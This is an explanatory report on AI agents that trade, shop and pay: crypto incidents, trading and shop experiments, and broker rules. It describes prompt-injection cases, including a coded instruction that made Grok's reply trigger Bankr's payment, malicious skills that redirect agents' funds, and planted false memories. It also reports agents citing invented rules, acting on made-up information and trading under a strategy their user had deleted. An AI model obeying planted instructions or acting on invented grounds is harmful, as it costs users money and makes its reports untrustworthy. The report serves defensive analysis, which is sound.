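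### A chatbot's reply that triggered a payment

Bankr is a service whose bot carries out crypto transactions for people who write to it on X. On May 4, 2026, the bot reported that it had sent 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet assigned to Grok, xAI's chatbot on X. The transfer appears on the blockchain. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet sent in morse code* valued the tokens at $155,000 to $200,000.

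The explanation of the cause comes from posts on X, and the message that started the incident is no longer online. The attacker reportedly hid a payment instruction in coded text. Grok decoded it and posted the result as a public reply that tagged Bankr's bot, and the bot treated the reply as an order. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* adds that the attacker used a gifted NFT, a unique digital token, to enable transfers from the wallet.

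Grok did nothing very unusual here, since people often ask chatbots to decode puzzles. Hostile input was able to start the transfer because Bankr was badly designed and let a public reply authorize a payment.

Bankr's developer, who posts as 0xDeployer, said an earlier version of the agent ignored replies from Grok, but this block was missing from the latest rewrite. Knight's order router had also lost its protection in a code change.

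It isn't clear who lost money. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and 0xDeployer said nobody at xAI administered this wallet. The attacker returned about 80% of the funds. CryptoSlate valued the rest at $31,000 to $40,000, and Bankr planned to discuss it with the coin's community. The AI Incident Database lists DRB holders and wallet owners among those harmed, but its entry is based on two news reports whose headlines give different amounts, $150,000 and $200,000.

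### Malicious add-ons

An attacker can also reach an agent through software that its user installs. OpenClaw users can download "skills," packages of instructions for the agent, from a marketplace called ClawHub. A skill runs with the agent's access to files, passwords and accounts.

In February 2026, the security company Koi Security reported 341 malicious skills. More than 100 of those in the main campaign posed as crypto tools such as wallets, according to SC Media. Bitdefender found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analyzed from the marketplace's first few weeks. Malicious skills could make up a much larger or smaller share of those people installed.

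ClawHub then began scanning skills for malware. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills available for download between February and May. Some targeted traders with software that steals data from Macs, disguised as an assistant for the charting service TradingView.

One of the five skills did not steal directly. It offered to compare brokers, banks and crypto exchanges for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, but it took its recommendations from a list of about 60 products with referral links, which the publisher could change at any time after the user had installed the skill. A user might have opened a real account at a real broker without knowing that someone had earned a commission for recommending it.

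Another skill instructed agents to pool their users' money in its operator's wallet before the launch of a new coin. The operator could buy the coin first, at the lowest price, and sell after the launch. Outsiders might mistake the agents' activity for real demand. Bots can trade alike by accident when many copy a popular strategy, but here someone coordinated them for profit.

ClawHub removed all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. The evidence that they existed is strong because Unit 42's researchers examined the files. But Unit 42 gives no total for victims' losses, and its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against this kind of attack. The data-stealing skills belong under stolen access because they were built to collect credentials. The other two are cases of hostile input.

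### The $6.3 billion theft from Binance

The largest theft involving an AI tool happened at Binance in October 2026 and began when people downloaded the wrong software. *Binance: Hackers used fake job interview to compromise computers in attack* (2026), a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, summarizes the exchange's initial report.

In June, an employee on Binance's wallet team downloaded a tool that hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the employee's credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets. In September, a second engineer downloaded malicious code after a job interview with a fictitious company. On October 20, the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' computers.

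Nine days later, the attackers began moving coins. They took more than 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, from five of Binance's wallets in four minutes, and were still taking coins nearly four hours after the first theft. Binance froze about $2.85 billion of assets and said it was repaying every customer whose funds the attackers had stolen. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers, but North Korea denies the accusation.

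People disagree about AI's role. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now," according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). In the headline *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, Landymore (2026) blames employees who let AI write their software.

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, thinks only the use of Binance's own tool was new. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the other steps, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, and says "none of it required a model."

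Segal's view fits Binance's timeline best. In that timeline, AI played a part in one step, between the second engineer's computer and the wallet developers' computers. The attackers may have used AI in other ways, but fake interviews and tampered downloads are old techniques. Zhao's explanation also makes the theft sound harder to prevent than it may have been. Segal also has a commercial interest, because Cybore sells a system that looks for suspicious activity on video calls. But that interest gives Segal more reason to stress the fake interview than the AI tool.

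The attackers therefore relied on stolen access, and an AI tool helped them get further. The same could happen on a much smaller scale at home. Someone who takes over a laptop can give orders to any agent running on it, and the agent may be able to reach a brokerage account, an inbox and a payment card that the thief couldn't open directly.

### Would a trading bot's safeguards have helped?

Most of these losses would have been smaller with limits that careful users of trading bots already rely on:

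| Case | Main cause | Most useful limit |
|---|---|---|
| aixbt | Probably stolen access | Daily cap on payments |
| Lobstar Wilde | Agent error | Never send more than the agent just bought |
| Grok and Bankr | Hostile input, bad design | Approved recipients only |
| Data-stealing add-ons | Stolen access | Trade-only keys that work only from listed addresses |
| Coin-pooling add-on | Hostile input | Approved recipients only |
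| Referral add-on | Hostile input | None of the usual ones |
| Binance | Stolen access | Hourly cap on each wallet |

A cap of $1,000 a day, enforced by software that neither the agent nor the dashboard could change, would have reduced aixbt's loss on the first day by about 99%. The same cap would have blocked more than 99% of the transfer from Grok's wallet. A kill switch would have been too slow in both cases, because nobody can stop a single crypto transfer halfway.

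A dollar cap might not have worked for Lobstar Wilde, because its software would have needed a value for the tokens. If it had used what the wallet had paid for them, it would have calculated about $300 and allowed the transfer. B2C2's order limit had a similar weakness because it ignored the asking price. A better check would compare quantities of the same coin. The software could have refused to send more tokens than the agent had just bought. Knight's router needed a similar comparison.

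A dedicated account normally limits the loss to the money its owner puts in, but Lobstar Wilde also shows that this limit can fail for a crypto wallet, because anyone can send coins to it. Pash put in $50,000, and strangers added tokens with a quoted value of several times that. A stranger's gift reportedly expanded what Grok's wallet could do. An agent's wallet should therefore ignore permissions that arrive as gifts and automatically move any surplus to a wallet the agent can't use.

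After the theft, 0xDeployer pointed account owners to controls Bankr already offered, including restricted API keys and a switch that stops Bankr from acting on replies on X. The switch would have prevented the transfer, but nobody was looking after Grok's wallet, so nobody had turned it on. Binance makes API keys read-only by default, which is safer in this respect because it protects even users who do nothing.

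Limits on API keys wouldn't have stopped the harm from every add-on. A list of approved internet addresses would keep a thief from using a stolen key on another computer, but the thief could still send orders through the infected one. No spending limit would have detected the referral scheme, because the user would have been opening an ordinary account. Comparing prices without the agent's help is probably the best defense.

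Halting withdrawals stopped the thieves who attacked Binance's customers in 2018, but the attackers in 2026 could move coins directly out of the exchange's own wallets, and Binance said that suspending withdrawals alone couldn't stop them. If each wallet could have sent at most 1% of its starting balance per hour, and a developer's credentials couldn't have changed that limit, the attackers could have taken no more than 4% in four hours. The exchange would need a way to raise the limit when many customers withdrew at once, and that procedure would also have to be hard to hijack.

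### How crypto publicity distorts the record

Attention can earn a crypto project money even when the news is bad. After Lobstar Wilde's mistaken transfer, people mocked the agent on X and traded its coin, and every trade paid a fee into its wallet. Within an hour, the coin's total market value was higher than before the transfer. By the end of the day, according to Pash, the wallet held more than $300,000, six times what it had started with.

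An owner in this position has a reason to publicize a loss, exaggerate it or even stage one. Nothing suggests that Pash staged this one, but blockchain records alone can't rule it out, because they show a transfer to a friend the same way as a transfer to a stranger.

Incident databases can repeat the distortion. The OECD's entry on Lobstar Wilde records the $441,000 valuation as the value of the holdings and omits the recipient's much smaller sale. The OECD's monitor also includes *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade Without Built-In Loss Limits* (2026), which describes a new product that lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade on users' accounts. That entry is about potential harm, so counting it as a loss would overstate the number of actual losses.

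Agents' mistakes in ordinary brokerage accounts are harder to find, because the records are private and a mistaken purchase of $400 in shares doesn't make news. The Information reported that Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for their agents by early July 2026, mostly to experiment, and that some used them mainly for research. The article mentions no losses caused by an agent's mistake. In August, Finder used Lobstar Wilde as its example of such a mistake, but noted that the agent wasn't connected to a brokerage account.

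If one in 100 of those 70,000 accounts had made a single unintended trade, there would have been 700 mistakes, possibly none of them publicly reported. Robinhood is better placed to count them because, according to Finder, its support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did. Published totals from those comparisons would be better evidence of the risk to retail customers than another story about a crypto wallet.

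## Experiments with AI agents that trade, buy and pay

Experiments can estimate how often agents fail, which incident reports cannot. The best-known experiment gave six language models real money to trade with.

### Six models with $10,000 each

In October 2025, the AI research lab Nof1 started the Alpha Arena contest, in which six models traded on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid for 17 days with $10,000 each. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire, with leverage of up to 20 times. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the procedure. Every two or three minutes, each model received the same instructions, recent prices and its own account details, and output an order or a decision to hold. The models received no news, and people could not intervene in the trading.

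Only two models made money. Published figures for the other four differ, as a comparison of Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) with the final balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* shows:

| Model | Return, Sina | Return, from ForkLog's balances |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-Max | +22% | +22% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +5% | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% | −42% |
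| Grok 4 | −45% | −58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% | −46% |
| GPT-5 | −63% | −59% |

The ranking could easily have been different if the contest had ended on another day. A little over two days in, Claude's account was up 23%, slightly more than the winner's final return, but it finished the contest with a large loss. Much of the early gain came from one position of 0.62 bitcoin, worth about $67,000, which Claude had opened when its whole account was worth about $10,300. Bitcoin then rose less than 3%, and an automatic order closed the position at a profit of about $1,840 before fees.

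Qwen made only 43 trades in the contest and Gemini made 238, but patience may not explain Qwen's win. In Nof1's next contest, from November 20 to early December 2025, Qwen made 1,418 trades in one account. Eight models traded tokens that follow US technology stocks in that contest, under four sets of rules, with $10,000 in each of the 32 accounts.

Sina reports that only six of the 32 accounts made money and that the 32 together lost about a third of their value. The best model, Grok 4.20, gained 35% under one set of rules but 12% across all four. Picking the best of 32 accounts has the same problem as picking the best of many backtests. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, concluded that handing money entirely to a language model did not yet work. Nof1 had not started its next season by late November 2026, so its results cover models that are now at least a year old.

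### Measuring how much is luck

Other tests have run for longer or used more controls. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) let models trade on live prices for 50 days, and AI-Trader also used live prices. *StockBench* (2025) replayed several months of prices for large US companies and found that agents rarely beat simple baselines, even though it didn't charge them trading costs. *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that the software built around a model affected results more than the choice of model.

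A live test can't accidentally reveal future events to a model, but nobody can rerun it to check whether the model was lucky. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, therefore replayed three periods many times: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. Six models made 91 runs in total. Each run started with $100,000 of simulated money, and the agent could trade 56 large US stocks once every five trading days.

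Two runs of the same model in the same period, differing only in a random setting, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. A single run is therefore weak evidence of which model is better.

Returns can also be misleading when an agent holds more or less stock than the market. All six models lost less than the S&P 500 in 2022, but they held only 44% of their money in stocks on average that year. Wang estimated how much of each run's return came from its exposure to the whole market and to groups such as growth stocks. The remaining return, called alpha, might reflect skill at choosing stocks. None of the 91 runs had an alpha statistically distinguishable from zero, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year.

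The typical run's alpha had a standard error of about 7.2% a year. With that much uncertainty, it would take many years of results to tell a moderately skilled agent or trading bot from a lucky one, far longer than the 17 days of Alpha Arena's first contest.

To get more data, Wang looked at individual decisions, comparing each of the agents' 9,101 purchases and sales with the same trade in a random stock from the same industry on the same day. The average run ranked at the 54th percentile, while an agent with no skill would rank at the 50th. In 2020, the agents made a mistake that many human investors make, selling as the market fell and buying back too slowly. They had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak, 14% at the bottom and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

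Headlines didn't help either. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash earned about as much when Wang hid the news or gave them news about the wrong company as when they had the right news. A backtest that matched headlines to prices by date could have made the headlines look useful. Tested that way, a simple rule that traded on company results gained 0.32% per trade, but it lost 0.07% when it could trade only after the headlines came out. Many companies publish results after the market closes, so matching by date lets a program trade on news before it is published.

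Wang tested small and mid-size models, each with a general prompt and no research tools. A stronger model or a better-informed agent might do better.

### Thousands of agents with their owners' money

The largest published experiment with real money ran for 21 days in February and March 2026. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3,505 users each funded an agent to trade 12 memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies that people buy mostly for fun or speculation. Users could write a strategy and adjust settings such as trade size, but only the agents could choose what to buy and sell.

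Only 16.2% of the agents finished in profit, and the median agent returned about 49 cents on the dollar. Users as a group still withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited, so those with larger accounts probably lost a smaller share or left more of their money uninvested. Every trade cost 2.3%, so a coin had to rise almost 5% before an agent could sell it without a loss. The company that ran the service published these results itself, even though they reflect poorly on it.

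The agents also traded alike, and 1,544 of them bought the same coin within an hour on March 1. They didn't communicate, but they all used the same model and saw the same prices, and each purchase made the coin look more popular to the rest. On 3,878 occasions, at least ten agents sold the same coin within ten minutes. These trades are concrete evidence for the general worry that agents running on similar models will herd, although the effect would be smaller in a market with more kinds of traders.

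The same company later ran a service where several hundred agents traded perpetual futures, mostly with simulated money at live prices. Over one week in August 2026, 15% of active agents made money, compared with 53% of a sample of retail accounts on the exchange Hyperliquid. The sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may overrepresent successful traders.

One costly mistake was that agents ignored a coin's volatility when choosing leverage. Their median leverage was five times for both the least and the most volatile coins, although prices of the most volatile moved almost six times as much. At that leverage, a typical hourly move of 0.3% in one of the least volatile coins changes the value of the user's stake by 1.5%, while a typical move of 1.75% in one of the most volatile changes it by almost 9%.

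A more expensive model might not have fixed this. In 416 situations replayed from the service, Claude Fable 5's trades were not measurably better than those of a Qwen model that cost one twenty-fifth as much to run. The replay covered only short-term trading decisions, so it doesn't show that the two models would be equally good at shopping or resisting a scam.

### An AI shopkeeper that gave too many discounts

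In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the older model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, which Anthropic called Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for much less than they had cost. Anthropic concluded that Claudius had made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully.

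Six months later, Anthropic reported that the shop had mostly stopped having weeks with a loss. It had switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and made several other changes:

- Claudius could always see what each item had cost.
- It could collect payment before ordering an item.
- It had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer.

Anthropic considered the required research one of the most useful changes. But it had also changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period, and employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts, so the experiment can't show how much each of these contributed.

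Anthropic had less success with a second agent that supervised Claudius. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but the supervisor tripled the number of refunds. It refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Both agents used the same model, so the supervisor shared many of Claudius's weaknesses. An ordinary program that blocked any sale below cost would have been a more reliable check on prices.

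Newer models were still easy to persuade. One employee told Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a certain name for the supervisor. Claudius accepted this and then announced that another employee had been elected chief executive. The two agents were also ready to agree in advance on a price for a large order of onions, until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal quickly manipulated a similar machine when Anthropic let them test it, according to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

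Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made them act like a friend of the customer, which is an awkward trait in an agent that controls someone else's money. But Claudius could not make payments itself and had to check with a person before buying anything, so the experiment doesn't show how much it would have lost on its own.

Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, later opened a San Francisco store in April 2026 where an agent called Luna chooses the products and prices. The headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes one early result. A limit on how many of each item the store can stock could prevent that mistake, even if the agent had a convincing reason for buying more.

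A single shop can't show how often such mistakes happen. Andon Labs also runs a simulated test, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes. Each model manages a vending machine for a simulated year, and some suppliers try to take advantage of the model. Its score is the average over five runs.

### Agents that bargain with other agents

If sellers use agents too, a buyer's agent may face a better negotiator. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings without asking anyone for approval. The 69 employees who took part had a budget of $100 each, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* (2026). The agents completed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*.

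Some agents used Claude Opus and others used Claude Haiku, a weaker model. VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* says that Opus agents got $2.68 more per item as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers. Each difference is more than a tenth of the average price, but participants whose agents used Haiku did not clearly notice their disadvantage.

An approval prompt probably wouldn't have helped, because a user who sees a plausible price of $24 can't tell that another agent would have paid $22. A better check would be to compare the price with those of similar items elsewhere. The participants were colleagues trading small things, so they had little reason to cheat one another.

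Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested larger markets by simulating customers and businesses, each with its own agent. The models tended to take the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer. Software could easily wait for more offers, for example by collecting five and shuffling them before showing any to the model.

Some of the simulated businesses also tried to manipulate the customers' agents. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all the attacks, while GPT-4o and two smaller models sent every payment to the malicious businesses under the strongest prompt injections. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but the results show that agents with the same job and limits can differ greatly in how easily a malicious business can take their users' money.

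### False memories, bad data and signed purchases

An attacker can tamper with an agent before it makes a payment. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025), a study led by Princeton researchers, tested agents built with ElizaOS, a popular framework for crypto agents. The researchers planted false records in an agent's stored memory, which the agent later treated as a true account of earlier events. Their tests covered more than 150 crypto tasks and 500 attacks.

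Adding security warnings to the prompt didn't reliably protect agents whose memories were corrupted. Training the model to resist such attacks worked considerably better. A limit on payees would be useful because it doesn't depend on the agent's memory. If the user keeps the list of permitted payees where the agent can't edit it, a stranger stays off the list even when the agent falsely remembers the user approving them.

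*TradeTrap* (2025) corrupted parts of trading agents, including their market information and records of their holdings, and then ran the agents on past US stock prices. Even a small change to one part could lead an agent to put too much into a few stocks and lose heavily. The user's software can catch a false record of holdings by comparing it with the broker's, but false news is harder to catch because there may be no official record to check it against.

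In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user digitally signs a mandate stating what the agent may buy, so that the seller and the payment company can check that the user authorized the purchase. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested a shopping agent that used the protocol and found that simple hostile prompts could change how the agent ranked products and make it reveal private data.

The user's signature can be valid even when someone has manipulated the agent. Suppose a user signs a mandate for running shoes costing up to $120, and hostile text on a web page leads the agent to choose a $119 pair worth $30. The purchase is within the mandate, so the payment goes through. A mandate that names the shoes and the seller would prevent this, but then the user has to do most of the shopping.

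### Instructions to the model and limits outside it

Models can follow simple instructions about money quite well when nobody is trying to mislead them. Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% of its money in cash when markets looked uncertain or risky. The instruction lowered the share held in stocks in all six pairs of runs, by an average of 30 percentage points. It also reduced the largest fall in the account's value by about nine percentage points.

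Barton and colleagues had a much worse result when they told agents to calculate how far a price could move before forced liquidation. Unlike Wang's instruction, this one didn't tell the model what to do with the money. The agents did the calculation in 45% of the cases where they opened a position, but the size of their bets stayed the same. Positions with a stated calculation ended in liquidation more often than those without one, 5.8% of the time compared with 1.2%.

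Small changes to a prompt can also have large effects. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving a sentence about fees from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first, without rewording it, raised the share of agents' explanations that mentioned fees from 3% to 74%.

During testing, the agents also cited rules that nobody had written in 57% of their decisions to sell. Changes to the prompt cut this to 3%. In the live run, Barton and colleagues still found invented information behind 13% of trades early on and 6% three weeks later, though the test and live figures may not be directly comparable. On the company's later service, one agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted.

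The memecoin experiment also had limits outside the model. The software that carried out the agents' trades had no permission to withdraw funds or change users' settings. It could trade only the listed coins, and it rejected any trade above a maximum size or at too poor a price. A tricked agent therefore couldn't have sent its user's money directly to a stranger. But these limits didn't make the trades profitable, and the median user still lost about half of their money.

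A limit can reduce trading losses if it applies to the trades themselves. For the later service, Barton and colleagues calculated how the agents' results would have changed if each position had closed automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The rule would have improved the result by an average of 0.39% per position, or $39 on a $10,000 position. About 60% of that improvement came from avoiding forced liquidations. The rule would have reduced the agents' losses, but even the best of the 16 exit rules they tried was not clearly profitable.

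These protective orders can also fail. During one two-day period, a technical quota left 24 of 35 new positions without them. A safer system would send the purchase and the protective order together, and refuse the purchase if it couldn't place both.

Training a model to resist attacks works well with a spending limit, because training reduces the number of successful attacks and the limit reduces the loss from each one. Training alone still leaves a risk when attackers can keep trying, because an attack that succeeds 1% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts. If the agent can pay new sellers no more than $100 a month in total, the user loses at most $100 a month to these attacks, however many succeed.

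### How the experiments compare with real losses

Several experiments reproduced faults that had already cost people money. Lobstar Wilde gave away 52 million tokens after losing track of how it had got them, and the agents in Barton and colleagues' study also acted on outdated or invented information. Lobstar Wilde's habit of giving coins to beggars was similar to Claudius's habit of giving discounts. Hostile text led to both the payment from Grok's wallet and the payments to malicious businesses in Microsoft's simulation.

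The losses are quite different in size and speed, though. Incident reports mostly describe a large sum leaving a wallet in one transfer, while agents in the experiments usually lost money gradually through poor trades, unnecessary fees and overly generous prices. A user who had read only the incident reports might prepare for theft and overlook an agent that wastes $20 a day.

Experiments also provide little evidence about stolen access, which was probably behind aixbt's loss and certainly behind the Binance theft. Researchers usually test whether hostile text can mislead a model, but a thief with the user's password doesn't need to mislead the model.

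An ordinary user's chance of losing money to an attack depends on how often their agent encounters it, as well as how often it works. Suppose an attack works on 10% of the agents that read it, but only one web page in 100,000 contains it. An agent that reads 1,000 pages a month then has about a 0.1% chance of being successfully attacked that month. Researchers can measure the 10% in a laboratory, but they can only learn how common such pages are by looking at what agents read in everyday use. The pages will become more common if the attacks make money, because thieves will create more of them.

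Experiments with small stakes may miss other problems. Anthropic's employees were haggling over snacks and secondhand goods, and many enjoyed looking for weaknesses in the AI shopkeeper. A criminal who could take $5,000 from each of 1,000 users would have much more reason to keep trying, and would be less likely to reveal which method worked.

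## Broker terms and financial rules for AI agents

Robinhood tells customers that they "assume all risk for trades executed by AI agents" and that every investment decision is theirs, even when the agent places the order. India and the EU have detailed rules for automated trading, but US regulators have said little about what a broker owes a customer whose agent makes a mistake.

### What Robinhood lets an agent do

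Robinhood customers can connect an outside agent, such as ChatGPT or Claude, or build one in the app. Robinhood announced the in-app version on September 29, 2026, four months after it began allowing outside agents. Both kinds can trade only in a dedicated account. According to Finder, they can now trade stocks, options and crypto, but not futures or event contracts, which are bets on yes-or-no outcomes.

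An outside agent can still read the details of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, including positions and watchlists. An agent needs some of this to check whether a portfolio holds too much of one industry, but Robinhood gives the same access to an agent that buys $100 of a single stock and needs none of it. The credit card connection is narrower, since by default Robinhood shows the agent only its virtual card. Only the customer can change the card's spending limit.

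Once the AI company behind an outside agent has the data, that company's terms apply. 卜 reports in *睡着觉也能炒股？* that, for the in-app agents, Robinhood says the AI companies have agreed not to retain any data.

Customers get a notification whenever their agent trades, and they can disconnect it with one tap. However, disconnecting an agent doesn't undo its trades. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, says that turning the agent off does not cancel orders Robinhood has already received. The customer contract may differ from the employees' version, but it is unlikely to differ on this point.

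According to Robinhood (2026), an in-app agent needs the customer's approval for each trade unless the customer turns approvals off. An outside agent can trade without asking if the customer has told it to, and card purchases need approval only if the customer opts in. The in-app default is the safest of these for people who never look at their settings, although many people approve requests without reading them.

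Robinhood also plans a feature called Loops, which will repeat an instruction around the clock. In the employee test, similar automations could run every minute. A normal US trading day has 390 minutes, so a loop that mistakenly bought $5 of stock every minute would spend $1,950 in a day. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that customers can limit how much an agent trades at a time. That wouldn't stop this loop, because each purchase is tiny, but a limit on the daily total would.

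### A disclaimer written for outside agents

Robinhood says it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents." That is reasonable for an agent the customer brings from elsewhere. But Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, the web page advertising the in-app agents, repeats the sentence, even though Robinhood chooses which models to offer and supplies the tools. In the employee agreement, Robinhood calls the in-app agent a "first-party experience" that runs on another company's model, and says it does not write or endorse the model's answers.

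The disclaimer also fits awkwardly with Robinhood's offer to have support staff check an agent's actions against the customer's instructions. Robinhood did not promise to pay if the two differ. Under the employee agreement, the only remedy for testers who are unhappy with the agent is to stop using it, unless their ordinary customer agreement provides another. The agent doesn't pass on complaints typed into its chat. Testers also accept responsibility if the agent's trading amounts to market manipulation, whether or not they intended it.

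### How much money the agents control

The number of users has grown quickly. Robinhood counted more than 70,000 accounts for AI agents in early July and more than 150,000 customers with such accounts by late September. Accounts and customers aren't exactly comparable, but the second figure is the better guide to current use.

On October 27, Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told investors that customers held more than $250 million in these accounts, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is about $1,700 for each of the 150,000 customers, or probably somewhat less if more people had joined by then. The agents controlled about 0.06% of the almost $400 billion that Robinhood held for its customers.

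Robinhood says agents use its tools nearly 30 million times a day, and many of those tools only fetch information, such as a stock's price. Roberts instead writes that agents were "transacting" on the platform that often. The figure works out to about 200 uses per customer per day, which would be an extraordinary amount of trading but is unremarkable for software that keeps checking prices.

### Limits at other brokers

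Several competitors offer similar products. Miczulski's comparison, *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, describes their main safeguards, but the site that published it takes payment from companies it features.

| Company | Product | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | Outside and in-app agents | Dedicated account |
| Public | Agents | Customer approves each agent before it starts |
| Coinbase | Coinbase for Agents | Customer limits trade size and spending |
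| SoFi | Composer | Customer sets rules and can backtest them |

Public's approval seems to apply to the agent, while Robinhood's in-app setting applies to each trade. A single approval saves the customer from repeated prompts, but it can't catch a mistake that first appears later. SoFi's Composer is closer to a trading bot because it follows rules the customer has set, which also makes it easier to test.

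Coinbase compares its product to giving the agent a gift card instead of the whole account. This is a good description of a spending limit, as long as the customer doesn't keep topping it up.

### A customer who gives an agent $2,000

Suppose a customer with $50,000 at Robinhood moves $2,000 into an agent's account, and the agent can only buy stocks with cash. If everything it buys becomes worthless, the customer loses $2,000, or 4% of their money. The agent can't sell anything in the customer's other accounts, which hold the remaining $48,000. It also appears unable to refill its own account through Robinhood's connection, because none of the tools Robinhood listed in June moves money.

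The agent can still see the $48,000. A stranger who tricked it into revealing what it can read would learn how much the customer has and which stocks the customer owns, and could then pose as a Robinhood employee much more convincingly over the phone.

Borrowing can also put the other accounts at risk. For example, if the agent's account allows margin trading, the agent could borrow $2,000 to buy $4,000 of one stock. If the stock falls 60% overnight, the shares are worth $1,600. Selling them leaves $400 of the loan unpaid, so the customer has lost $2,400 before interest. FINRA's standard margin disclosure warns that a firm can sell assets in any account the customer holds with it to cover a shortfall, so the $400 could come out of the $48,000.

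Someone who buys an option can't lose more than they paid for it, but Robinhood warns that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment. The simplest protection is to open the agent's account without margin and leave those strategies disabled.

If the customer keeps refilling the account, losses can exceed $2,000 over time even if the balance never does. An agent that loses $500 a month, with the customer replacing the money each time, will have lost $6,000 after a year. A virtual card with a $500 monthly limit could add another $6,000. The customer can avoid this by setting a total for the year and stopping when the agent has used it up.

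Fees also matter in a $2,000 account. Robinhood sells data feeds for its in-app agents at $5 to $30 a month. The most expensive costs $360 a year, so the agent would have to earn an extra 18% a year to cover it. Robinhood also charges for most of the models, though the cheapest is free until the end of 2026.

Under US tax law, the agent's trades can delay the customer's deduction for a loss, even if the accounts are separate and neither the customer nor the agent makes a mistake. If the customer sells a stock at a loss from the main account and the agent buys the same stock within 30 days, the customer generally can't yet deduct the loss on as many shares as the agent bought.

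### India's rules for retail algorithms

Most rules on automated trading apply to firms, but India's also cover individuals who trade through a broker. SEBI published its framework in February 2025, and it has applied to all stockbrokers since April 2026. It has several parts:

- Each order from an algorithm carries an identifying tag issued by the exchange.
- A customer's program must connect to the broker from a fixed internet address.
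- Customers who write their own algorithms must register them with the exchange, through the broker, if they send more than ten orders a second.
- Companies that sell algorithms must register them. If a company keeps an algorithm's logic secret, it must also register as a research analyst.
- The exchange can use a kill switch to stop all orders with a particular tag.

The threshold of ten orders a second mainly helps exchanges deal with very fast trading. It does little to protect a customer whose faulty program trades slowly. A bot that mistakenly buys $100 of a coin every five seconds is trading at a fiftieth of the threshold, yet it would empty a $2,000 account in under two minutes.

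The tags are more useful. They made SEBI's study of traders' losses possible, and US brokers could collect similar data on AI agents fairly easily, since the agents already trade in accounts of their own. The tags also let an exchange use the kill switch on one faulty product without stopping everyone else's.

Fixed addresses and registration suit AI agents less well. An agent may run on an AI company's servers and share its internet address with thousands of other users. Checking the address would then block a thief who uses a stolen key at home, but not one who uses the same application. Registration requires a strategy to describe, and companies must register again when they change the logic. An agent that decides afresh each morning what to buy has no fixed logic to register.

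### The EU's repeat limit

Since 2018, an EU regulation called RTS 6 has set rules for investment firms that trade by algorithm. Firms must test an algorithm away from the live market before using it, then introduce it with cautious limits. They need a kill switch that can immediately cancel all their unfilled orders, and their monitoring must produce alerts within five seconds of a problem.

RTS 6 also requires a firm's system to disable a strategy after it has run a set number of times, and to keep it disabled until a designated member of staff turns it back on. With a limit of three purchases, this control would have stopped the faulty bot after it had spent $300. The control doesn't depend on judging whether purchases are sensible, so it would work just as well on an AI agent.

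RTS 6 applies to firms, so someone whose agent trades through an ordinary online broker generally doesn't have to follow it. A broker could still offer its customers a repeat limit. If an agent is supposed to buy when the price falls, the customer could set the limit to one purchase a day, and the broker would hold any further orders until the customer responded.

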